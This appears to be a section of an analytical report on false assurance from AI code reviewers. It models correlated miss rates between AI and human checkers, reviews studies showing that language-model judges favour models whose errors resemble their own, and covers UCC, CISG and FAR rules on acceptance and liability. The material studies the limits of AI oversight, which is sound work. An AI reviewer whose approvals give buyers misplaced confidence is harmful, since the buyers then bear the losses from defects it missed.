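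In a study of doctors training as radiologists, an AI's opinion affected their confidence more than their judgment. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had 10 trainees rate images of 223 breasts for signs of cancer and say how confident they were. Four weeks later, the trainees looked at the same images with an AI's findings and their own earlier ratings in front of them.

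In 325 of the 2,230 readings (14.6%), the trainee kept the same rating and changed only their confidence in it. The trainees said they made 271 of these changes because they trusted the AI over their first judgment, and only 18 because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. The study's figures imply that 200 of the 325 changes came after the AI had reported no findings, which is the result most like an AI reviewer's approval.

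Across all readings, confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times. The share of readings with high confidence rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. The share that exactly matched the rating of two experts went from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because a trainee is more likely to be right if a useful AI agrees. The AI also seems to have helped with the more serious cases. With it, the trainees gave a suspicious rating in 82% of the readings that the experts had rated suspicious, up from 72%. The study did not test whether the trainees would have become more confident on a second look without AI. But the results show that confidence can rise a good deal while accuracy on the full scale barely changes.

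This kind of change would be invisible in a software project. An engineer who already thought the payments module was fine would accept it before and after reading "no blocking issues" in an AI review. The review would only make the engineer more confident, and perhaps less willing to re-examine the module when a colleague later mentions that the bank's servers are sometimes slow.

### How the supplier's confidence reaches the buyer

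The developer who overrates the module usually works for the supplier, while the retailer decides whether to accept it. No published study seems to have examined whether a developer's confidence reaches a buyer through a status report, so the rest of this account is an inference from experiments on the separate steps.

Suppose the contractor's developer tells a project manager, "I think it's done. The tests pass and the AI review was clean, though I haven't tried it with a slow bank." The manager, who has several projects to report on, writes to the retailer, "Payments module complete, tested and AI-reviewed." This message is true, but it doesn't tell the retailer that the developer was somewhat unsure and that nobody tested late replies from the bank.

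Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that losing the "I think" could matter. Participants thought a language model's answer most likely to be right when the text began with "I am sure", less likely with "I am somewhat sure", and least likely with "I am not sure". A retailer may read a contractor's report more critically than these participants read the model's answers. Still, if readers take such wording seriously, a report that leaves out the developer's doubts will make the module seem safer than the developer thought it was.

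The retailer's suspicion of a contractor who wants to be paid helps against deliberate exaggeration, but it may not help much against a sincere mistake, because the developer believes the claim. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, developers asked whether their code was secure would have said "yes" about 70% of the time, but every program had a security flaw.

A developer's "yes", like an AI approval, is useful only if it is less common for defective work than for sound work. Suppose 20% of modules have a serious defect, and developers are confident about 90% of the sound modules and 80% of the defective ones. About 18% of the modules they are confident about are then defective, which is close to the 20% for all modules. The retailer therefore learns very little from asking the developer, even though the developer knows the code best.

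The retailer may also count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example with 100 modules, the AI reviewer approved 82, of which 10 were defective. Suppose the developer is confident about all 82 because the AI reviewer approved them. The retailer hears about both the approval and the developer's confidence, and assumes that the confidence is separate evidence that halves the odds of a defect. It therefore estimates that about 6% of the approved modules are defective. The actual share is still 12%, because the developer's confidence was based only on the approval.

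## How the errors of several checks combine

A retailer that wrongly counts the developer's confidence as separate evidence can also wrongly treat two inspections as independent. Suppose the AI reviewer misses 20% of serious defects and the retailer's engineer misses 15%. The retailer may multiply the two rates and conclude that only 3% of serious defects get past both. That is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning the engineer is equally likely to miss a defect whether or not the AI caught it.

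### Why the miss rates do not simply multiply

Let *a* be the AI reviewer's miss rate, *h* the miss rate of a person working alone, and *k* the person's miss rate on the defects that the AI missed. The AI misses a share *a* of all defects, and the person then misses a share *k* of those, so

share of defects missed by both = *a* × *k*.

A buyer who assumes the checks are independent uses *h* instead of *k* and estimates the defects that get through as *a* × *h*. If *k* is twice *h*, twice as many defects get through as the buyer expects.

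The circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* supplies all three numbers. The robot's marks left out 5 of 96 defects, so *a* is 5.2%. People working alone missed about 16% of those five, so *h* is 0.16, and people inspecting after the robot missed 34%, so *k* is 0.34. (The unrounded average gives the 15% reported earlier.)

Suppose there are 10,000 defects. The robot misses about 520 of them. A buyer who assumes independence expects the person to miss 16% of these, leaving 83 defects, or 0.8% of the total. The person actually misses 34%, leaving 177, or 1.8%. A person working alone would miss 1,600. The pair therefore misses about a ninth as many defects as the person alone, but about twice as many as the buyer expects.

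These percentages are shares of defects, but the retailer also wants to know what share of the modules it accepts is defective. In the earlier example of 100 modules, the AI approved 82, of which 10 were defective. Suppose the engineer inspects all 82 and rejects no sound ones. With a miss rate of 16%, the engineer would let through 1.6 defective modules on average, about 2% of those accepted. With a miss rate of 34%, the engineer would let through 3.4, or about 4.5%. A retailer who assumed independence would therefore have a false assurance of a little over 2 percentage points.

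### When adding the AI makes the result worse

In that example, the engineer would have done slightly better without the AI. An engineer who worked alone and missed 16% of the 20 defective modules would have let through 3.2, compared with 3.4 after the AI review. The robot missed only one defect in twenty, but this AI reviewer misses half of them, too many to make up for the engineer's weaker inspection.

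The break-even point follows from the formula. If people keep all the AI's correct warnings, the pair misses *a* × *k* of the defects and the person alone misses *h*. Adding the AI therefore makes matters worse when

*a* > *h* / *k*.

With the circuit-board figures, the break-even point is 0.16 / 0.34, or about 0.47. If *k* equals *h*, the break-even point is 1, and the AI cannot increase the number of missed defects. If the person accepts everything the AI approves, *k* is 1, and the AI helps only if it misses fewer defects than the person would alone.

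The 0.47 is very uncertain because each group had only about 20 people. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the spread of their scores, runs from 0.25 to 0.9. The break-even point also depends on *h*, and rises to 0.59 if *h* is the rate at which people working alone missed defects in the whole experiment, about 20%. In the British eye-tracking study of mammograms, readers working without the AI missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed. When they worked with the AI, they missed 61%. The ratio is 0.48, close to the first figure, but both studies are small, so the agreement may be luck.

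People also dismiss some correct warnings. If they dismiss a share *c* of them, the pair misses *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*, and the break-even point falls to (*h* − *c*) / (*k* − *c*). In the mammography experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked, or roughly 8% of those it marked if about half of the 316 correct first readings of cancers were the AI's. With *c* at 8% and the circuit-board figures for *h* and *k*, the AI would do harm if it missed more than about 31% of defects.

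Shen and colleagues found that AI reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong Django patches, depending on the model and effort setting. The two best settings were close to the break-even point of 47%, and the other seven were above it. Taken literally, this means that most of these reviewers would leave the retailer with more defects than if its engineer worked alone.

That conclusion is uncertain because *h* and *k* come from students inspecting circuit boards, while *a* comes from AI models judging patches. Nobody measured how many of those patches a person would miss. If a person working alone would miss 60% of them, the break-even point would be at least 0.6, because *k* cannot exceed 1. The disputed labels also matter, because the best reviewer accepted only 35% of the wrong patches whose labels were not in dispute. On short programs with planted bugs, where newer models missed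 about 1%, an AI reviewer would almost certainly help.

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives rough values for one coding task. GPT-4 missed about 58% of the planted issues, and developers missed about half with or without its help. Assuming the developers kept all its correct findings, *k* was about 0.86 and the break-even point was 0.58, equal to GPT-4's miss rate. An AI can therefore miss more than half the defects without making the final result worse.

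### Reduced effort and hard defects

There are two reasons why *k* might be higher than *h*. The person may check less carefully after the AI, or the defects that the AI missed may be hard for everyone. To separate these causes, let *m* be the rate at which people working alone miss the defects that the AI missed. Then

*k* / *h* = (*m* / *h*) × (*k* / *m*).

The first factor measures how much harder the AI's missed defects are to find than defects in general. The second measures how much worse people are at finding those defects when they inspect after the AI.

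An experiment can measure both factors if everyone inspects the same items, including defects the AI caught and defects it missed, and a random half of the inspectors see the AI's verdicts. The circuit-board experiment came close to this design because its groups inspected the same images. People working alone missed 16% of the five defects that the robot left unmarked and about 20% of all defects, so those five were slightly easier than average. The whole increase therefore came from how people inspected after the robot.

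The experimenters chose which defects the robot would leave out, but a real AI reviewer may miss a defect for the same reason a person might. For example, the double charge in the payments module is hard for either to spot from the payment code alone, because part of the cause is on another page of the retailer's website.

Sossavi and colleagues used a real AI but did not separate the two causes. Their second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers (62%) that the first reader had missed, while radiologists reading first missed about 16% of all cancers. Every second reader saw the first reader's marks, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the difference came from weaker checking. Hard cases probably explain part of it, since the cancers that second readers missed or dismissed were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, compared with an average of about 16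 mm for all the cancers.

Multiplying average miss rates can give the wrong answer when some defects are harder to find than others, even if everyone tries equally hard and nobody sees anyone else's work. Suppose half of all defects are easy and each person misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each person misses 30%. The average miss rate is 16%, so multiplication predicts that two people will both miss 2.6% of defects. But they both miss 0.04% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, which averages 4.5%.

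In general, the share of defects that both checks miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across defects. It equals the simple product only if all defects are equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee used this idea to model software failures, and Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods. In their version, the covariance between the two methods' miss rates replaces the variance. If the defects that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer defects than the product of their average miss rates predicts. A retailer whose engineer simulates a slow bank might get this benefit, because the test does not depend on noticing anything in the code.

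### Programs written separately that fail together

The classic test of independence in software is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

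Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program processed radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was admitted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

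The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. The total is about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared failures occurred across both universities. Even the student with the most experience of similar systems made several mistakes that others had made. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

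No student saw another's program or was reassured by an earlier check, so complacency cannot explain these results. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder than others. Testing may also remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, a buyer of code that has passed its tests should expect the remaining defects to be the kind that several checkers miss.

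The experiment used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the same specification with 23 models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

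Changing the company or the language often did not help. In 158 pairs of programs from different coding agents, both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

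Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But a buyer who assumed that the programs failed independently, and so multiplied their failure rates, would have expected groups of three to average only about 0.3 failures per million.

### Errors that language models share

An AI reviewer can fail in the same way as the coding agent whose work it checks. If an agent writes the payments module on the assumption that no reply from the bank means no charge, a reviewer that makes the same assumption will miss the error.

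Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

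Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often one model fails when the other does, so it is not the *k* in the formula for two checks. But it does affect how many wrong answers get through when a reviewer works out its own answer and approves any answer that matches. Suppose such a reviewer is wrong on 40% of the questions that the first model got wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the reviewer approves 24% of the first model's wrong answers. If each instead chose at random among three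 wrong answers, the reviewer would approve 13%.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same one. As a result, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match in this sense on 82%. An older measure, which the researchers extended, asks how far the actual matching exceeds this level:

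*κ* = (observed matching − matching expected by chance) / (1 − matching expected by chance).

A value of 0 means the errors overlap as much as those of independent models, and 1 means they coincide completely. For two checkers with the same miss rate *h*, *k* = *h* + *κ*(1 − *h*). If each misses 10% of defects and *κ* is 0.5, the second misses 55% of the defects that the first missed. Together they miss 5.5% of all defects, instead of the 1% that multiplying their miss rates would give. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model favors and how strongly.

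Researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

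Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Like Kim and colleagues, they measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and the models they used are now old. Finding a defect in a program is a different task, so these results give a reason to expect that models reviewing code will miss some of the same defects, but do not show how often this happens.

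### A model that reviews its own work

Two experiments from 2026 tested this more directly by comparing a model's review of its own work with one by another company's model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean, including short programs and technical tutorials. Claude reviewed the pieces in a new session, without access to the original conversation, and GPT-5.4 reviewed them separately.

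In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those Claude missed. Neither model saw the other's review, so neither was relying on the other. Some errors were probably hard for both models to find.

Claude and GPT-5.4 together still found more of the errors (57%) than two separate reviews by Claude (43%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from a third company, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

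These counts are approximate because a program matched the models' comments to the planted errors, partly by Korean keywords. It may have undercounted the errors Claude found, since Claude wrote many of its comments in English. The main comparison also used one of the more favorable pairs of runs. In the other runs, the mixed pair found as few as 45% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found as few as 30%.

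In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and returned a final program instead of a verdict.

| | Codex wrote the program | Claude wrote the program |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that failed before review | 33 | 10 |
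| Failing programs fixed by the same model | 21 | 3 |
| Failing programs fixed by the other model | 26 | 3 |
| Working programs broken by the same model | 6 of 83 | 3 of 106 |
| Working programs broken by the other model | 5 of 83 | 13 of 106 |

Claude left 21% of Codex's failing programs unfixed, while Claude and Codex each left 70% of Claude's unfixed. Only ten of Claude's programs failed, and it seems more likely that Claude had already avoided the easier mistakes and left problems that were hard for both models than that it was blind to its own mistakes. A reviewer's miss rate on one agent's code may therefore greatly underestimate its miss rate on code from a better agent.

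If the retailer's contractor switches to a stronger coding agent, fewer defects may reach the AI reviewer, but those that do may be harder to spot, as with code that has already passed tests. If the share of defective modules falls from 20% to 10% and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 30% to 60%, the share of all modules that are both defective and approved stays at 6%. A retailer who kept using the old miss rate would expect it to fall to 3%.

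## Who pays when a defect appears after acceptance

A retailer that underestimates how many approved modules are defective will set aside too little money to deal with them. The retailer bears the cost unless the supplier, the maker of the AI reviewer or an insurer has to pay.

### The loss the buyer did not price in

For a series of similar deliveries that a buyer accepts after an AI approval,

unpriced loss = number of deliveries × (actual − believed remaining defect rate) × loss per defect × share of the loss not recovered.

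Suppose a retailer accepts 100 modules and believes that 2% have a serious defect, when the actual figure is 9%. Each defect costs $50,000, and the retailer bears 80% of that. It expects to lose $80,000 but on average loses $360,000. The retailer did not price in the difference, which is 100 × 0.07 × $50,000 × 0.8 = $280,000.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 9% is the defect rate that remains after review by the best reviewer in the Django experiment, if one patch in six was wrong before review. The other figures are illustrative. If the actual rate were 3%, the low estimate for that reviewer, the unpriced loss would be $40,000.

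The formula also assumes that the retailer knows how much it will recover. If it expects to recover 80% of each loss but recovers 20%, it will budget only $20,000, and the gap grows to $340,000.

A cap on the supplier's liability could limit the retailer's recovery to 20% of its loss, and the share falls as the loss grows. If the contract limits the supplier's payment to the module's price of $10,000, the retailer recovers 20% of a $50,000 loss but only 1% of a $1 million loss.

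### What acceptance changes under US sales law

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, governs sales of goods. Courts disagree about whether custom software counts as goods, but many apply Article 2 to it.

Before acceptance, a buyer can generally reject goods that differ from the contract in any respect. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-606* lists three ways to accept them. After a reasonable opportunity to inspect the goods, the buyer can tell the seller that they conform or that it will keep them anyway. It can also let that opportunity pass without rejecting them, or treat them as its own, which probably includes using a payments module on live orders. The buyer only needs to have had an opportunity to inspect, so a retailer whose engineer skipped the inspection because of the AI approval has still accepted the module.

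Under the New York State Senate's *Section 2-607* (2014), a buyer that has accepted goods must pay the contract price and can no longer reject them. The buyer also has to prove any breach. It loses every remedy unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the breach. If it gives notice in time, it can still claim damages.

To give notice, the buyer only has to tell the seller that there is still a problem with the purchase, according to the section's official comments, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes. An email reporting that some customers had paid twice would probably be enough. The buyer does not need to list every objection or threaten to sue. A buyer that proves its damages can also deduct them from any part of the price it still owes.

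A buyer that wants to return the goods must revoke its acceptance. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-608* allows this if the defect substantially reduces the value of the goods to that buyer and one of the following is true:

- The buyer reasonably expected the seller to fix a defect, and the seller did not do so in time.
- The buyer did not know of the defect, and accepted because it was hard to discover or because of the seller's assurances.

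The buyer must revoke acceptance within a reasonable time, and before the goods change substantially for reasons other than their own defects. A retailer that has spent six months rewriting parts of the module may therefore be unable to return it. The retailer can still claim damages for the double charge, and a buyer that does revoke can claim damages too.

An inspection can also weaken a buyer's rights. The law adds implied warranties to many sales, such as a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary use. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316*, a buyer who examines the goods as fully as it wants before signing the contract, or refuses to examine them, has no implied warranty against defects that an examination should have revealed. Law Journal Newsletters (2017) warned that buyers could lose this protection merely by inspecting goods before purchase.

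The risk that inspection will remove the buyer's implied warranties is small for custom work. The official comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's text of the section distinguish an examination before the contract from an inspection before acceptance. The retailer signed its contract before the module existed, so its later inspection does not remove the implied warranties under this rule. A refusal to examine counts only if the seller demanded a full examination.

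The retailer's own specification may be a bigger problem. According to the same comments, a buyer's detailed specifications normally displace implied warranties that conflict with them. A contractor could argue that the specification listed everything the module had to do and didn't mention late replies from the bank. The retailer could answer that an implied promise not to charge customers twice doesn't conflict with anything in the specification, so it still applies.

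### International sales and government purchases

If the contractor and the retailer are in different countries, the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) may apply instead, unless they exclude it. Under UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods* (1980), published by the UN's trade law commission, the seller is liable for a defect that existed at delivery even if it shows up later. But the buyer has duties of its own:

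- Article 38 requires it to examine the goods, or have someone examine them, in as short a period as is practicable.
- Article 39 requires it to describe the defect to the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or ought to have done so. The outer limit is two years after the buyer received the goods, unless a contractual guarantee provides otherwise.
- Article 40 removes these defenses from a seller that knew of the relevant facts, or could not have been unaware of them, and did not disclose them.

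UNCITRAL's digest of court decisions (2016) describes buyers who lost all their remedies because they examined goods too late. Some courts start from an examination period of about a week, while others have allowed up to a month. For hidden defects, courts have often counted the time from when the defect became apparent, as one court did for a grinding machine that broke down about two weeks after the buyer began to use it.

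The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the US government's rules for purchases. Its clause *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), still in use in 2026, makes acceptance "conclusive, except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or as the contract otherwise provides. If an exception applies, the government can require the contractor to correct or replace the goods at no extra cost, or to repay a fair part of the price.

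The line between latent and other defects therefore matters much more under this clause than under the UCC. If an ordinary test with a slow bank would have exposed the double charge, the defect was not latent. A federal agency that had accepted the module would then have no claim unless another exception applied, while a private retailer under the UCC could still claim damages if it gave notice in time.

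The FAR also determines when federal buyers may rely on a contractor's checks. For many smaller purchases, the government must leave inspection before delivery to the contractor. It must not do so if the contracting officer decides that the government needs to test the goods in advance or judge the contractor's working methods. The officer must consider the intended use, the potential losses, the likelihood that the contractor will fix defects without a dispute, and the cost of inspection. A payments module would be a strong candidate for government testing because one defect can affect thousands of customers.

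### When software and services fall outside sales law

A contract to write a custom module combines a product with a service, and US courts usually ask which part predominates. Gottlieb (2015), in *Installation Failure*, found that courts routinely apply this test to software, though the US Supreme Court had not decided whether software is a good or a service. According to an online text from UC Berkeley, courts have generally treated software as goods even when the contract included some services. *Drawing Inferences from CISG Opt-Outs* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2023) describes how US courts use the same test for the CISG and apply the common law if services predominate.

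The 2022 UCC amendments write a version of this test into the statute. According to the Washington State Legislature's summary, Article 2 applies to an entire mixed transaction if the sale of goods predominates. Otherwise, the UCC rules cover only the parts that concern goods. Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments* (2025) notes that New York's version includes rules for these transactions, and KJK's *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments* (2026) gives its effective date as June 3, 2026. Courts must still decide whether custom code that a contractor sends over the internet counts as a good.

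Courts applying the CISG have split too. According to UNCITRAL's digest, some treat only standard software as goods, while another has included custom software. A market research study does not count as goods, according to the same digest. A buyer of analysis, or of a contract drafted by a law firm, will therefore usually have to rely on the terms of its agreement and on general contract law.

General contract law is often less favorable to the buyer at delivery than the law on sales of goods. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, an old New York case that Gottlieb cites, a builder who installed a different brand of pipe of equal quality was not liable for the difference. A buyer of goods could in principle have rejected pipes of the wrong brand.

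Professionals usually promise reasonable care, not a perfect result, so a client who finds a mistake in a financial analysis must show that a competent analyst would have avoided it. The analyst might point to the AI approval as evidence of care. The client could reply that a competent analyst does not rely on an AI check alone. *Mata* and *Noland* give this reply some support, but the courts in those cases enforced lawyers' duties to the court and did not rule on what the lawyers owed their clients.

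### If the supplier ran the AI reviewer

In the payments example, the contractor ran the reviewer and sent its report with the module. If the retailer wants to return the module, it can argue that the report was an assurance that led it to accept the module. No court appears to have decided whether an AI approval counts as such an assurance.

The official comment on Section 2-608, which the D.C. Council publishes, supports the retailer. Under the comment, assurances can come from the circumstances as well as from explicit words, and they matter because "they induce the buyer to delay discovery". A report that ends "no blocking issues" can easily cause that delay. The comment also covers assurances made in good faith, so it makes no difference whether the contractor was honest.

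The contractor can reasonably answer that the report describes the result of a review, and that the reviewer did find no blocking issues. The acceptance must also have been reasonably induced, and a company that buys software should arguably know that AI reviewers miss defects. The retailer may have trouble proving that the report influenced anyone if its manager signed without reading it.

The retailer's case would be stronger if the contractor had offered the report as a reason to accept, or if the contract had required an AI review before delivery. It would be weaker if the report had stated that nobody tested late replies from the bank.

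According to *Sales and Leases Outline*, a guide for law students, a seller's reasonable assurances can make it unnecessary to show that a defect was difficult to discover. The assurance therefore matters most for defects that a reasonable inspection would have found. If a defect is hard to discover, the retailer can rely on that difficulty and does not need the report. A test with a slow bank is fairly simple, so the retailer has a poor argument that the double charge was hard to discover.

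A specific statement in the AI report could also become an express warranty, a factual promise about the goods that forms part of the bargain. "The module never charges an order twice" is much more likely to count as one than "no blocking issues". A general disclaimer at the bottom of the report might not cancel such a promise. LexisNexis' *Drafting Landmines* describes a case in which the court rejected the supplier SunOpta's argument that a general statement in its contract had canceled its product description.

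The review log may also help the retailer, because an AI reviewer can name a defect and still approve the work, as the Django experiment showed. If the log shows that one of the contractor's developers dismissed a remark about late replies, the retailer could argue under Article 40 that the contractor could not have been unaware of the problem. The contractor could not then object that the retailer examined the module late. What should happen is less clear if nobody at the contractor read the log.

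Proving what a supplier knew can be difficult. Adensamer's *Case 1518* summarizes a 2012 Austrian Supreme Court decision about paprika powder that the parties had agreed should not be irradiated. The buyer tested the powder for purity but not for irradiation, because the irradiation test was slow and expensive. It discovered the irradiation only after using the powder in its products. The court had to consider when the burden of proof under Article 40 can shift from one party to the other.

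Federal buyers are better placed to see a contractor's inspection records because the FAR clause requires the contractor to record all inspections under its inspection system, with their outcomes, and make the records available to the government. If AI review is part of that system, the records should include the failed reviews as well as the final pass. An ordinary retailer has no similar right to see records before a dispute unless its contract provides one.

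### If the buyer ran the AI reviewer

A retailer that runs its own AI reviewer cannot claim that the approval was the seller's assurance. It may also have to defend how well it examined the work.

Suppose an AI reviewer examines and approves a ready-made payments module for the retailer before the retailer signs the contract. The contractor could argue that the retailer examined the module as fully as it wanted, so the implied warranties do not cover defects that the examination ought to have revealed. The official comments hold a professional buyer to the standard of a professional in the field, and a professional might have tested how the module handles a slow reply from the bank.

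The retailer could rely on another part of the same comments, under which an examination that did not allow testing does not exclude the warranty against defects that only a test would reveal. If the AI reviewer could read the code but not run it with a simulated bank, the retailer may keep its warranty against the double charge. This argument is weaker if the reviewer could run the code but did not, as often happened with the agents that Yang and colleagues tested.

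*Sales and Leases Outline* describes a 2011 aircraft dispute in an Arizona federal court, *Ram Head Outfitters v. Mecham*, that offers a rough comparison. The buyer's mechanic made a halfhearted inspection, and an annual inspection soon after delivery found serious defects that made the plane unsafe. The first inspection did not remove the implied warranties, because the buyer had relied on the seller's assurances and could not have recognized the defects from the mechanic's work. A retailer could compare a superficial AI review to the mechanic's inspection, but a court might be less sympathetic because the retailer chose the reviewer's settings and may have an engineer who could have recognized the defect.

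Whether a court would treat an AI review as an examination is an open question. The CISG allows a buyer to have others examine the goods, and the UNCITRAL digest gives customers, subcontractors and experts as examples. It also reports a decision that the buyer remains responsible for their examinations. If courts extend that approach to AI, the buyer will bear the consequences of the AI reviewer's mistakes.

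The retailer may be worse off if its reviewer found the defect and nobody acted on the finding. If the review had described the double charge, the contractor could argue that the retailer should have discovered it on the day of the review. If the engineer read the finding and the retailer still accepted the work, the retailer generally could not revoke its acceptance over that defect unless it had reasonably expected the contractor to fix it.

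### If a third party ran the AI reviewer

Section 2-608 refers to the seller's assurances. If a software marketplace reviews the module and publishes an approval, the retailer would probably have to show that the contractor had adopted that approval, for example by quoting it in an offer. Otherwise the retailer could rely only on the difficulty of discovering the defect, or on its contract with the marketplace.

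Parties to an international sale can agree to have an outside institution examine the goods, but a certificate does not necessarily end the buyer's right to complain. In a 1998 Swiss case in the UNCITRAL digest, a buyer of cocoa beans had accepted a quality certificate before shipment so that the seller could be paid. The court still allowed the buyer to examine the beans after delivery and dispute their quality. By analogy, a retailer that releases payment for a module because a marketplace's AI approved it might still keep its right to test the module.

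### What the buyer should have discovered

Under both the UCC and the CISG, the time for giving notice can start before the buyer knows of the defect. Suppose the retailer accepts the module in March, the bank's servers slow down in November, and the retailer reports the double charge the next day. The contractor could argue that an hour of testing in March would have revealed the defect, so the notice is eight months late. The retailer would answer that a reasonable buyer with a clean report from its supplier would not have run that test.

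Two decisions in the UNCITRAL digest reached different results for buyers that relied on the seller. In 2012, the Austrian Supreme Court allowed a buyer of seat belts to rely on strength tests that the seller regularly carried out and documented. The two companies had a long business relationship, and the buyer also tested some belts itself. In 2006, a German court ruled against a buyer that had accepted goods without any examination because it trusted the seller's sales manager, a former employee of its previous supplier.

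An AI approval is between the two. Like the seat belt tests, it is a documented check of the particular product. But a strength test measures the property that matters, while an AI reviewer gives a judgment whose error rate the buyer usually does not know. The Austrian decision therefore better supports a retailer that has worked with the contractor for years and tests some of the modules itself than one that only reads the approvals.

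Courts have also considered the buyer's expertise, the cost and difficulty of the examination, the risk of large losses, and whether the goods had already passed an inspection before delivery. One German court held that a buyer of video screens had no duty to check them for basic electrical safety features. The retailer could argue that charging a customer only once is an equally basic feature of a payments module.

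Better AI reviewers could make this standard stricter for buyers. If a five-dollar review would usually find a certain kind of defect, a court might decide that a buyer who skipped the review should have found the defect. Fewer defects would then count as latent. A buyer whose AI reviewer approved the module could argue that the defect was latent because the reviewer missed it. That would be weak evidence, because current reviewers may also miss defects that a careful engineer would catch.

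Once customers start to complain, the retailer can hardly claim that it had no reason to investigate. False assurance can still delay the investigation. A team that trusts the approval may spend weeks blaming customers' browsers or the bank before anyone examines the module again, and by then the deadline for giving notice may have passed.

Parties can avoid some of these disputes by writing the expected defect rate into the contract. In another German case in the UNCITRAL digest, a seller of television sets had promised to pay the buyer's repair costs if more than 5% of the sets were defective. The court held that the seller had to keep this promise even though the buyer had not met its usual duties to examine the goods and give notice.

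### Disclaimers in the terms of AI review tools

The maker of an AI reviewer will rarely pay for a defect the reviewer missed. Business terms for AI services commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, exclude liability for lost profits, and cap the provider's total liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. The UCC's rules on sales of goods let sellers exclude implied warranties if the wording is conspicuous, but it is doubtful that those rules cover an online review service.

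AI review costs so little that a liability cap based on the fees paid leaves very little to recover. GitHub's highest estimate for a Copilot review was five dollars. At that price, a contractor that ran 1,000 reviews a year would have paid $5,000, a tenth of the $50,000 loss assumed for one defective module. A retailer that reviewed only 100 modules would have paid $500.

If the contractor ran the reviewer, the retailer normally has no contract with the toolmaker. It would have to claim against the contractor, which could then try to recover from the toolmaker up to the cap on the toolmaker's liability. A contractor that accepts unlimited liability to the retailer still cannot pass most of the loss on to the toolmaker, and a small contractor may not be able to pay it.

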